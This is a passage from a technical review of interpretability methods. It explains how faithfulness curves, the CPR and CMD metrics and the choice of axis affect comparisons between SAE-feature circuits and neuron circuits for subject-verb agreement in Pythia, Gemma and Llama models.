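A researcher can also rank the nodes by absolute score and keep the top k instead of setting a threshold. For a single task, both procedures trace the same curve, because each threshold corresponds to some k. Arora and colleagues describe their circuits as the k highest-scoring nodes, and vary k by moving the threshold. Each circuit in the series contains all the smaller ones. Trained masks have no such ranking, so the researcher has to vary the penalty and train a new mask for each point on the curve.

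The two procedures differ across tasks. Suppose the five strongest features for one grammatical construction have effects of −0.9, −0.3, −0.12, −0.06 and −0.02. On a harder construction, the gap in logit difference is half as large, and so is each effect. A threshold of 0.1 keeps three features for the first construction and two for the second, although the mechanism is the same. If the effects simply add up, the first circuit recovers 94% of the five features' total effect and the second recovers 86%. Dividing all scores by the task's gap in logit difference would remove this discrepancy.

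The number of features that matter also varies by task. If two features account for nearly all of the effect on one task, keeping the top 100 adds 98 features with scores close to zero. A task that depends on hundreds of nouns may need far more than 100. A threshold lets the number of features vary with the task, but a fixed k makes it easy to compare tasks using the same number of features.

### Why the curve can rise above 1 and fall back

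In the example, faithfulness reaches 1.10 at 1,000 nodes and then declines. The 1,000-node circuit has a logit difference of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the intact model. Restoring the other 9,000 nodes lowers the logit difference by 0.3, so they must on balance favour the wrong verb. If their effects are additive, each node contributes about −0.00003 on average. The opposing features can all be weak, and a ranking by absolute score will leave many weak ones until last.

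A ranking by signed score produces a larger overshoot because it puts every opposing feature last. Suppose the opposing features contribute −0.9 in total. Since the gap is 3.0, the supporting features contribute 3.9, and a circuit with all the supporting features and none of the opposing ones scores 3.9 / 3.0 = 1.30.

Curves can also dip when the circuit is small. The score falls below zero if a strong opposing feature enters the circuit before the features that outweigh it. Interactions between features can also cause a dip, because adding a feature that favours the wrong verb makes the circuit worse if it lacks another feature whose only role is to suppress the first. If the test set is small, a dip can also be a sampling error.

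### Axes, averages and error bars

On a linear axis from 0 to 10,000 nodes, the 100-node circuit is 1% of the way along, and the steep part of the curve looks like a vertical line. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. If the axis runs from 1 to 10,000, the 100-node circuit is halfway along it. The empty circuit cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so it needs a separate mark or a mention in the caption.

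The thresholds should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses 11 thresholds spaced this way, from 0.01 down to 0.000001. With linear spacing, nearly all the circuits would be small, and the last step would add most of the nodes.

Marks and colleagues plot a faint line for each of the four grammatical constructions and a bold line for their average. The faint lines show variation that the average hides. If circuits of 100 nodes score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on the four constructions, their average is 0.60, which matches none of them. The circuits at a given threshold may also differ in size. If they have 40, 60, 120 and 180 nodes, the average score doesn't correspond to any one size. Reading each construction's curve at a common size before averaging avoids this mismatch.

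Small test sets add uncertainty to every point. Suppose the circuit's logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. With 40 test prompts, the standard error of the average is 1.5 / √40 = 0.24. Dividing by the gap of 3.0 gives a standard error of 0.08 on the faithfulness scale. The 95% interval is then about ±0.16, so a score of 1.10 would be compatible with no overshoot.

However, that calculation doesn't account for the circuit and the intact model running on the same prompts. A prompt that produces a large logit difference in one usually does so in the other. If the gap between their logit differences has a standard deviation of only 0.6, the interval around the overshoot shrinks to about ±0.06, and 1.10 is clearly above 1.

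Both calculations assume the gap is exact, which a bootstrap doesn't require. The researcher draws 40 prompts at random from the 40 test prompts, allowing repeats, recomputes all the averages and the curve, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores at each size gives the error bar. Keeping each prompt's measurements together ensures that the circuit and the intact model are compared on the same prompts.

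This covers only the test prompts. A different training set might have produced a different ranking and therefore different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the connections between model components on ten samples of training data. Among connections whose average scores were not near zero, 9.1% scored positive on some samples and negative on others for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. An error bar that includes this variation requires repeating the scoring as well as the test.

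### The area under the curve and the distance from 1

To compare two ranking methods, a researcher could pick one circuit size and see which method scores higher there, but the winner might change at another size. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues therefore summarise the whole curve. Let k be the share of the model in the circuit, from 0 to 1, and f(k) the circuit's faithfulness. Their two measures are

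CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and values above 1 improve the score. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and values above 1 count against the method as much as values below it. CPR is suited to finding components that support the right answer, while CMD is suited to explaining the model's full behaviour.

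Since researchers test only a few sizes, they approximate each area with trapezoids, multiplying the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends. For the example curve:

| Share of nodes | Width | Average faithfulness | Area for CPR | Average distance from 1 | Area for CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.0030 | 0.700 | 0.0070 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.850 | 0.0765 | 0.250 | 0.0225 |
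| 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.075 | 0.4300 | 0.075 | 0.0300 |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.025 | 0.5125 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.022 | | 0.072 |

CPR is about 1.02 and CMD is about 0.07. The second row slightly overstates the distance because the curve crosses 1 between 100 and 1,000 nodes. With straight lines between the points, the exact area in that row is 0.0153, which makes CMD 0.065.

If a curve never rises above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so reporting both adds information only when the circuit overshoots. The clipped score that Wu and Barez proposed for single prompts is based on the same distance from 1 as CMD.

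Mueller and colleagues measure k in connections rather than nodes. A component counts as all its outgoing connections, and one of its neurons counts as the corresponding fraction of them. They test ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. These are spaced roughly logarithmically, but the areas are computed on a linear axis, so the interval from 50% to 100% covers half of the axis. A curve that stays at 0 until half the model is in the circuit has a CMD of 0.75, because the final trapezoid rises from 0 to 1. This is roughly what an uninformative ranking gets, since circuits chosen at random scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

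### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a task based on MIB in which research teams applied their methods to the same data under the same rules. BlackboxNLP is a workshop on interpreting language models. For circuits, participants uploaded either nine circuits or a score for every component. If they uploaded scores, the organisers built a circuit of each size from the top-scoring components. The tenth size is the full model, which needs no upload. The final evaluation used test prompts that the participants couldn't see.

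Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores from several gradient-based methods and a trained mask. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best baseline in the original benchmark, which applies integrated gradients to connections. Nikankin and colleagues kept that baseline's scores but changed how to select from them. A third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. On IOI, this worked well in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57.

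The benchmark ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. It therefore computes the two measures from different series of circuits, and a reader can't combine them to describe a single series. On IOI in Gemma 2, for example, the integrated-gradients baseline had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single curve can have both values, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 is 2.20 above 1, so CMD would have to be at least 2.20.

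Nikankin and colleagues noticed that ranking by absolute score can select too many connections that favour the wrong answer, so they first filled a fixed proportion of the circuit with the highest positive scores and then chose the rest by absolute value. They combined this with an optimiser that searches for the set of connections with the highest total score. CMD improved in four of six combinations of model and task on the public test set, but only slightly. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, it fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The optimiser was much better at maximising the total score than the benchmark's usual step-by-step selection, but its circuits were hardly more faithful, so the individual scores evidently don't add up to the effect of the set.

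The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the submission from Nikankin and colleagues had a better CPR than the baseline (1.22 against 1.05) but a much worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14). That test set contained only 50 questions, compared with 1,000 prompts for IOI. With so few questions and no error bars in the results tables, a CMD of 0.07 is not clearly better than 0.08.

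### What a linear axis does to SAE features

These measures work tolerably for connections between attention heads and MLPs, where useful circuits may contain several percent of the model. SAE circuits are a much smaller fraction of the whole. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAEs, lists 16,384 features for one residual-stream SAE in Gemma-2-2B (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). One such SAE at each of the 26 layers gives 425,984 features. On a linear axis covering all of them, circuits of up to 500 features occupy 0.12% of the length. The smallest circuit size in MIB, 0.1%, would contain 426 features.

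Suppose one ranking method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 50 features and another needs 500, and both curves rise in a straight line and then stay at 1. Their CPRs are 0.99994 and 0.9994. A researcher would much rather study 50 features than 500, but both scores round to 1.00.

Most of the axis covers features that have no role in the task. Once a circuit contains every feature that is ever active on the prompts or their counterfactuals, along with any error nodes, the remaining features can't change the result, because ablating them replaces zeros with zeros. If 20,000 of the 425,984 features are ever active, the curve is flat at exactly 1 over at least 95% of the axis. The scores also depend on dictionary size. Li and Subramani used a wider set of SAEs for the same model, with 1,703,936 features. In that set, 500 features make up only 0.03% of the axis, so the same curve over the first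 500 features would contribute a quarter as much to the score.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object to the linear axis even for attention heads. It gives the range from 1% to 2% of the heads the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They propose the circuit recognition score, which measures the area on a logarithmic axis. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, they show one curve that rises early and another that rises late and overshoots. The late curve does better on both CPR and CMD, but the early one does better on the circuit recognition score.

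On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 425,984, the first 500 features take up 48% of the length, so differences between small circuits noticeably affect the area under the curve. But the researcher has to decide where the axis starts. In the 10,000-node example, the average height of the curve is 0.95 if the axis starts at 100 nodes. If it starts at 1 node, and a single node recovers nothing, the average drops to 0.63. A published area on a logarithmic axis therefore can't be interpreted without its starting point. Listing faithfulness at a few fixed sizes, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 features, takes little more space and doesn't require choosing a starting point.

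### Picking one circuit from the curve

To study a circuit in detail, a researcher has to choose one circuit size, called the operating point. One popular choice is the "elbow", where the curve flattens because further nodes add little. Its location depends on whether the node axis is linear or logarithmic. In the example, the first 100 nodes add 0.006 each to faithfulness and the next 900 add less than 0.0006 each, so on a linear axis the curve bends sharply at 100. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 node, faithfulness rises by 0.30 per tenfold increase up to 100 nodes and by 0.50 from 100 to 1,000, which puts the elbow at 1,000.

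Another option is to fix the faithfulness in advance and take the smallest circuit that reaches it. This makes it easy to compare models, but the answer may fall between two tested sizes. For a target of 0.80, interpolating along a straight line between the points at 100 and 1,000 nodes gives 460 nodes on a linear axis and 251 on a logarithmic one. Testing more thresholds in that range is better than trusting either figure. If the curve isn't monotonic, larger circuits may miss the target after a smaller one reaches it, so researchers should state whether they are reporting the first crossing or the size beyond which the curve stays above the target.

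A researcher who wants to interpret the circuit may be limited by how many features a person can label. For this reason, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds aimed at small circuits with faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Their labels show a plausible route from the subject to the verb, but nearly four fifths of the gap lies outside the labelled circuits.

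*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* combines KL divergence and accuracy with the circuit's size and the accuracy left after removing the circuit. The researchers looked for the Pareto frontier, the circuits for which no other tested circuit was both smaller and closer to the intact model. This rules out circuits that are plainly worse, but it may not narrow the choice much. In the 10,000-node example, each larger circuit is closer to 1 than the one before, so all five are on the frontier. The researchers also used the two accuracy measures in the final selection, which was only partly automatic. In one Pythia model, the selected circuit kept 32.9% of the connections.

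Whatever rule the researcher uses to choose a size, they should apply it to prompts other than the final test prompts. If they pick the size where the test curve comes closest to 1, the choice will partly reflect favourable sampling errors, and the reported score will look better than it would on new prompts.

### A comparison that changes with the threshold

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much can depend on a fixed target. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. The "standard" copy received only ordinary training, while the "robust" copy also received adversarial training, in which small changes to the token vectors make the next token harder to predict. Both still solved more than 99% of IOI prompts.

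Judged by SAE features, the robust model looked simpler. SAEs with the same dictionary size and the same L0 reconstructed its activations more accurately, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant positions in the IOI prompts. Elimadi then tested whether the circuit was also smaller. For this he used the 32,491 connections between attention heads and MLPs instead of SAE features, ranked them with integrated gradients, and measured faithfulness at 16 sizes. The smallest tested circuits that reached each target had these numbers of connections:

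| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At a faithfulness target of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 80% and 85% the two models' circuits are the same size, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. The standard model has the better area under the curve on a logarithmic axis, 0.87 to 0.60. Elimadi regards any circuit below 85% as incomplete and bases his conclusion on the higher targets. By that standard, the circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled would be incomplete.

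The reversal comes from a long plateau in the standard model's faithfulness, which is 0.87 at 1,000 connections, 0.89 at 2,000, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.91 at 8,000. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the target can greatly change the circuit size needed to reach it. Lowering the target from 90% to 88% would halve the standard model's circuit from 4,000 connections to 2,000. The ties are also less exact than they look, because the sweep tested no sizes between 512 and 1,000 connections, and the two models may reach the same target at different sizes in that range.

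Neither curve is monotonic. The standard model's score falls to −1.08 at 32 connections, which means the circuit favors the wrong name more strongly than the model does when every connection is set to its value from the swapped-name prompt. Elimadi attributes such dips to ranking connections by absolute score, which includes opposing connections early. The robust model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 connections, drops to 0.92 at 4,000, and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. If the curve had to stay above 95%, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, reducing the robust model's advantage from eightfold to twofold.

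Elimadi computed each curve on a single set of 200 prompts without a bootstrap, so it's unclear whether the drop from 0.97 to 0.92 is real. The direction of the result at high targets is better supported, since all four robust models that passed his checks reached 90% and 95% with fewer connections than the standard model. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000.

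## What published faithfulness curves show

Two studies measured faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement with the same formula and nearly the same prompts, but their results differ on the advantage of SAE features. Marks and colleagues found that circuits of features need far fewer nodes than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that most of this advantage disappears when the neurons are taken from a different point inside the MLP, and that a different ranking method removes the rest.

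| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B |
| Nodes in one circuit | Attention, MLP and residual stream together | One kind at a time |
| What counts as a neuron | One number in an output or residual-stream vector | The same, or one hidden unit inside the MLP |
| Ranking | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and RelP |
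| Ablation | Mean at the same position | Mean, with zero as a check |

### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs on about 2 billion tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, they used the Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on the attention, MLP and residual stream of all 26 layers. They then ran the same search without SAEs, treating each number in an activation vector as a node. These neuron circuits have no error terms because they use the activations directly instead of reconstructing them.

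The sweep over node thresholds gave these approximate sizes, averaged over the four grammatical constructions:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that explain most of the behaviour | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Feature-circuit nodes to ablate to remove it | A few | A few |
| Neurons to ablate to remove it | Hundreds | Thousands |

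Neuron circuits are therefore about 15 times larger in Pythia-70M and 100 times larger in Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits could include error nodes.

All these scores leave out the first third of the circuit. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues give layer 2 as the starting point in Pythia-70M, whose layers are numbered 0 to 5. The omission applies to both features and neurons, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but a circuit that also had to recognise the nouns would need more nodes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a newer study of Pythia-1B, similarly excluded the layer 0 MLP at the subject because ablating it damaged the model globally.

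The lower half of the table comes from the completeness test. Ablating a few features removed the preference for the correct verb, even with every SAE error left in place, so the errors can't produce agreement without those features. But the faithfulness curves also fell when the residual-stream errors were missing, so agreement seems to depend on both the features and the errors.

Ablating a few nodes can destroy a behaviour even though about 100 are needed to reproduce most of it, because a chain of features works like an AND gate and fails if any link is missing. A small circuit can therefore have both a low completeness score and a low faithfulness score.

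### Why the hand-read circuits score only 0.21

Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one of 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B. Both have a faithfulness of 0.21, which is surprisingly low given that the faithfulness curves pass 0.5 at about 100 nodes for Pythia and 500 for Gemma.

The main reason is the high node threshold (0.1 for Pythia-70M and 0.073 for Gemma-2-2B), which kept the circuits small enough to label by hand. A lower threshold would have included more nodes and probably raised the score.

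The published sizes are also averages over four constructions, whereas the labelled circuits are for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees". If this construction scored 0.21 at 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, the other three would need to average about 0.60 for the mean to reach 0.50. That is plausible, because in simple agreement the subject is right before the verb, while here the model has to carry the subject's number past another noun. A longer chain of nodes also needs more of those nodes in the circuit before the score rises.

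Some of the 86 nodes can't contribute to the score because they are features of the embeddings and the earliest layers, and the evaluation begins after those layers. Marks and colleagues don't say how much each of these factors contributes.

With the earlier example values of 0.2 for the fully ablated model and 3.2 for the intact one, a score of 0.21 corresponds to an average logit difference of 0.2 + 0.21 × 3.0 = 0.83. The circuit still favours the correct verb on average, but much more weakly than the intact model does. The score is not the percentage of prompts that the circuit gets right.

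The labels describe two mechanisms for verb agreement. Some features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms, while others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help attention bring the number to the clause's last token. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track a noun phrase. One of them, in the residual stream of layer 12, is active throughout a phrase with a plural head noun but inactive on singular phrases nested inside it.

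In both models, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features, which is some evidence that these features aren't specific to one template. But a low score means that other mechanisms could be at work in the unlabelled part, and the labels are also incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret the error nodes directly, so they labelled them by their position or by the group of features they belonged with. In Gemma-2-2B they also excluded from annotation certain features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text, which can have large effects on the logits but which nobody could interpret.

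### Neurons before and after the down-projection

"Neuron" can refer to two places in an MLP. The MLP first expands the incoming vector into a longer list of hidden numbers and passes each through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the list by a matrix, the down-projection, which returns it to the width of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 hidden numbers and 4,096 outputs. Arora and colleagues call the hidden numbers MLP activations and the result MLP outputs. They argue that earlier work on circuits used the outputs as its neuron baseline, which made neurons look worse than they are.

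A small example shows the difference. Suppose a hidden neuron has strength 2 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and the down-projection writes it to four outputs in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Changing the noun from singular to plural then changes the outputs by (1, −1, 1, 1). If a later layer reads along the same direction, it receives

0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

When one hidden neuron spreads its signal evenly over four outputs, a circuit can preserve the whole signal with that neuron alone or with all four outputs. Any one output recovers only a quarter of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden neuron can spread its signal over 4,096 outputs.

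Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden neurons make a better basis because of the nonlinear function. It acts on each hidden neuron's value separately, which would encourage useful signals to form on individual neurons during training. No such function acts separately on the numbers in the MLP output, so a signal would be less likely to line up with any one of them. They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiments test only its consequence for circuit size.

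### The same task in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues built on the code and the four constructions of the earlier study, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per construction. They compared seven sets of possible nodes. Four sets contained neurons from the MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, respectively. The other three contained features of SAEs on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the activation had dimensions. As in the earlier study, an SAE circuit could include error terms.

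With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of MLP activations needed about 100 times fewer nodes than circuits of MLP outputs, and were only somewhat less sparse than SAE circuits. The attribution scores may explain why activations needed fewer nodes than outputs. Scores for MLP activations varied more and included more extreme values, so the top few hundred nodes accounted for a larger share of the effect. These nodes were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

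RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts when it estimates a node's effect, closed the remaining gap. With RelP's ranking, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete. RelP also improved circuits built from MLP outputs and residual-stream neurons. It only slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs, and it didn't improve those built from residual-stream SAEs.

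RelP may help most with small units such as neurons. On the MIB benchmark, where the components are attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.08 in Llama 3.1. The best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

The researchers checked whether their main result depended on the prompts, the ablation or the model:

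- *Unpaired prompts.* When they ranked nodes without counterfactual prompts, MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. The test itself used the singular and plural verbs as before.
- *Zero ablation.* They repeated the unpaired experiment with zeros instead of means for everything outside the circuit. MLP activations remained the sparsest basis and RelP the better ranking method.
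- *Gemma models.* In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They came close to SAE circuits, both for SAEs with about 16,000 features and for SAEs with about 65,000. The width of the SAE made little difference to the size of its circuits. Gemma-2-9B, tested with the narrower SAEs, showed the same pattern.

The Gemma results support a tie between neurons and SAEs less strongly than the Llama results do. Arora and colleagues describe Gemma's neurons as "competitive" with SAEs and as approaching their performance, and they give no node counts at a fixed level of faithfulness.

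Li and Subramani independently found a larger difference, also using Gemma-2-2B and integrated gradients but on a wider range of tasks. In one typical setting, the average circuit had 226 SAE features or 2,242 neurons. The ratio of neurons to features ranged from 8 to 19 across settings, although the two kinds of circuit did about equally well in tests of whether the model needs them and whether they are specific to a task. MLP outputs, the unfavourable kind of neuron, can't explain this gap. The paper's wider set of 1.7 million SAE features is about seven times the number of MLP neurons, which implies roughly 240,000 neurons. That matches the model's hidden MLP layers and is four times the number of MLP outputs.

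The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Arora and colleagues also found that neurons did worse than SAE features when ranked by integrated gradients. But together they show that whether neurons nearly match features depends on the ranking method, and perhaps also on the task. Subject-verb agreement may be an easy case for neurons, because grammatical number is a common two-way distinction that a model could well represent with a few neurons.

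### What changes and what survives

The second study shows that neuron circuits for agreement need not be 15 or 100 times larger than feature circuits. Those ratios are correct for the neurons that Marks and colleagues tested, but those neurons were outputs and residual-stream values, an unfavourable choice. A small, faithful circuit is therefore not by itself a reason to train SAEs on the MLPs. Arora and colleagues conclude that any new method for learning features should be compared against MLP neurons as a baseline. Neurons also reproduce the model exactly when all of them are intact, so there is no error term to explain.

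The feature circuits are as small and as faithful as before, and the challenge to them covers only MLPs. The study has no comparable set of hidden units for the residual stream or attention outputs, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that RelP makes neurons there as sparse as SAE features. Researchers who want to follow information through those parts of the model still have a reason to use SAEs.

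The case for features rests partly on people being able to understand them. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Among the 30 nodes with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause, features averaged 62.3 and neurons 30.2. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They often described the topic of a text and overlooked its grammar, so the ratings may be least reliable for features such as "plural noun".

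Features also did better than neurons in a second experiment by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it largely learned gender instead of profession. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time in Pythia-70M and their profession 61.9%. The researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features in the classifier's circuit most responsible for gender, and ablated them. The match with gender fell to 54.3%, close to chance, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%. Ablating 55 neurons chosen in the same way gave 73.2% for gender and 75.5% for profession. The neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession, so ablating them to remove the first also damaged the second.

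However, both experiments compared features with the same unfavourable neurons as the faithfulness curves did. They show that features are easier to interpret than individual numbers in an output vector, but not than hidden MLP neurons. Neither study gave raters hidden neurons and SAE features from the same MLPs and the same behaviour, which would be a fair test.

Some hidden neurons have interpretable roles. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used RelP to build a small agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. One group of neurons in the circuit is highly active on plural subjects but no more active on singular nouns than on non-nouns, which suggests that these neurons detect plurals. At the position where the model predicts the verb, some neurons promote the correct form and others oppose it.

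Other neurons are harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, using descriptions that a language model had generated for each neuron. The neuron with the largest effect at the subject is number 12,056 in layer 19. Its automatic descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to look at the examples that activate it most strongly to find that its negative values occur on plural subjects in English. Its positive values seem to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

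Arora and colleagues' case study of a different task is more encouraging but selective. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strengths of five of the six groups altered the model's most likely answer in the expected way. Their analysis left out the other 234 neurons, about 91% of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

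Neurons and learned features may also be less distinct than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP, closely match single neurons. In circuits, these matches are common in late layers but make up at most a third of the features in early ones. In late layers, keeping only the top-ranked neurons worked at least as well as using the full transcoder. Learned features may therefore add more in early layers. These transcoder results may not carry over to SAEs on MLP outputs.

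### Do node counts compare like with like?

Nodes in different bases differ in size, in how much information they carry and in how easy they are to name. Counting nodes leaves out these differences, so a ratio such as 100 features to 1,500 neurons needs interpretation.

Error nodes cause the most obvious distortion in node counts, because each one is a whole vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 100 features and 5 error nodes has 105 nodes but preserves 100 + 5 × 4,096 = 20,580 separate numbers, while a circuit of 200 neurons preserves 200. The figure of 20,580 exaggerates the difference, since most of an error vector may have nothing to do with the verb, but the count of 105 does not reflect the difference at all. Allowing error nodes favours the SAEs in the comparison by Arora and colleagues, which makes the neurons' near-tie with them more impressive.

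The number of active features, L0, also affects the comparison. Most SAE features are at zero on a given prompt, whereas nearly every number in an output vector is nonzero and could matter. A rough calculation for the models of Marks and colleagues shows the scale:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per token | 9,728 | About 180,000 |
| Active features per token | About 1,860 | About 7,800 |
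| Neurons per active feature | 5 | 23 |
| Neurons per feature-circuit node, from the curves | 15 | 100 |

(The Pythia-70M figures cover 19 vectors of 512 numbers. The Gemma-2-2B figures assume 78 vectors of about 2,300 numbers and an L0 of 100 for each SAE, because Marks and colleagues chose the SAEs closest to that value.)

Much of the features' advantage in these curves could thus come from the dictionary's own sparsity, leaving a factor of 3 or 4 that could come from the behaviour being concentrated in a small share of the active features. The calculation is crude, since inactive features can matter too and the evaluation skips the early layers. Low L0 is a legitimate advantage, since SAEs are trained to achieve it, but it isn't specific to agreement. The same explanation doesn't work for hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, because the model's nonlinear function rarely returns exactly zero.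 A circuit of 200 neurons is a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 per token.

A wider dictionary offers more features to choose from. The Pythia-70M SAEs have 64 times as many features as there are neurons in the same vectors. One way to adjust for this is to count the bits needed to identify the chosen nodes. For a six-token prompt, picking one neuron from 58,368 takes 15.8 bits, and picking one feature from 3.7 million takes 21.8. Identifying 100 features then takes about 2,180 bits and identifying 1,500 neurons about 23,700, a ratio of 11 instead of 15. Width therefore explains only a little of the difference. The calculation leaves out the information in the dictionary itself, whose directions already contain a great deal of information about the model before the search for a circuit begins.

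A wider SAE can also make a circuit need more nodes to do the same job, because it may split one feature into several more specific ones, as Li and Subramani point out. The similar results for narrow and wide SAEs in Gemma-2-2B suggest that this was not a large problem for agreement.

A smaller mismatch is that an SAE feature is never negative, while a hidden neuron can have one role when positive and another when negative, like the neuron in layer 19. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, in the Gemma transcoder it examined, neurons with any matching features had a median of two, usually one for each sign. A circuit of 200 neurons could therefore correspond to as many as 400 one-sided features.

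Both agreement studies count a unit separately at each token position. In the 500-node circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the neuron in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so one neuron accounts for three nodes. The noun-phrase features in Gemma-2-2B stay active over several tokens, so they probably also take up several nodes each. A circuit can therefore have far fewer distinct units to interpret than nodes, and longer prompts can make it larger without adding a new mechanism.

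The studies also differ in how much of the model a circuit has to cover. Marks and colleagues put attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes into one circuit. If a plural signal stays in the residual stream for four layers, the circuit can need four nodes there, besides the nodes that wrote the signal. Arora and colleagues test one kind of node at a time. When they ablate MLP neurons, attention keeps running and can carry the subject's number to the verb without adding a node. Their baseline, with every MLP neuron ablated, also retains whatever attention can do alone. The 200 neurons recover nearly all of what the MLPs contribute to agreement, but they don't fully explain how the model does it.

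For these reasons, the methods can't be ranked by comparing the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, the 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and the fewer than 20 features that a trained mask needed in Gemma 9B. A useful comparison changes only the basis, keeps the model, prompts, ablation and places covered by the circuit fixed, and reports error nodes and distinct units separately. The comparison of MLP activations with MLP outputs comes closest to this, since both describe the same MLPs and neither has error terms.

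## Testing whether the selected features are necessary and specific

A faithfulness score of 0.9 shows that the selected features are sufficient for most of a behaviour, on average over the prompts tested and with everything else overwritten in the way the researcher chose. It doesn't show whether the model needs these features, because a different set might also be sufficient. Nor does it show whether the same features matter on every prompt, or whether they are specific to this behaviour.

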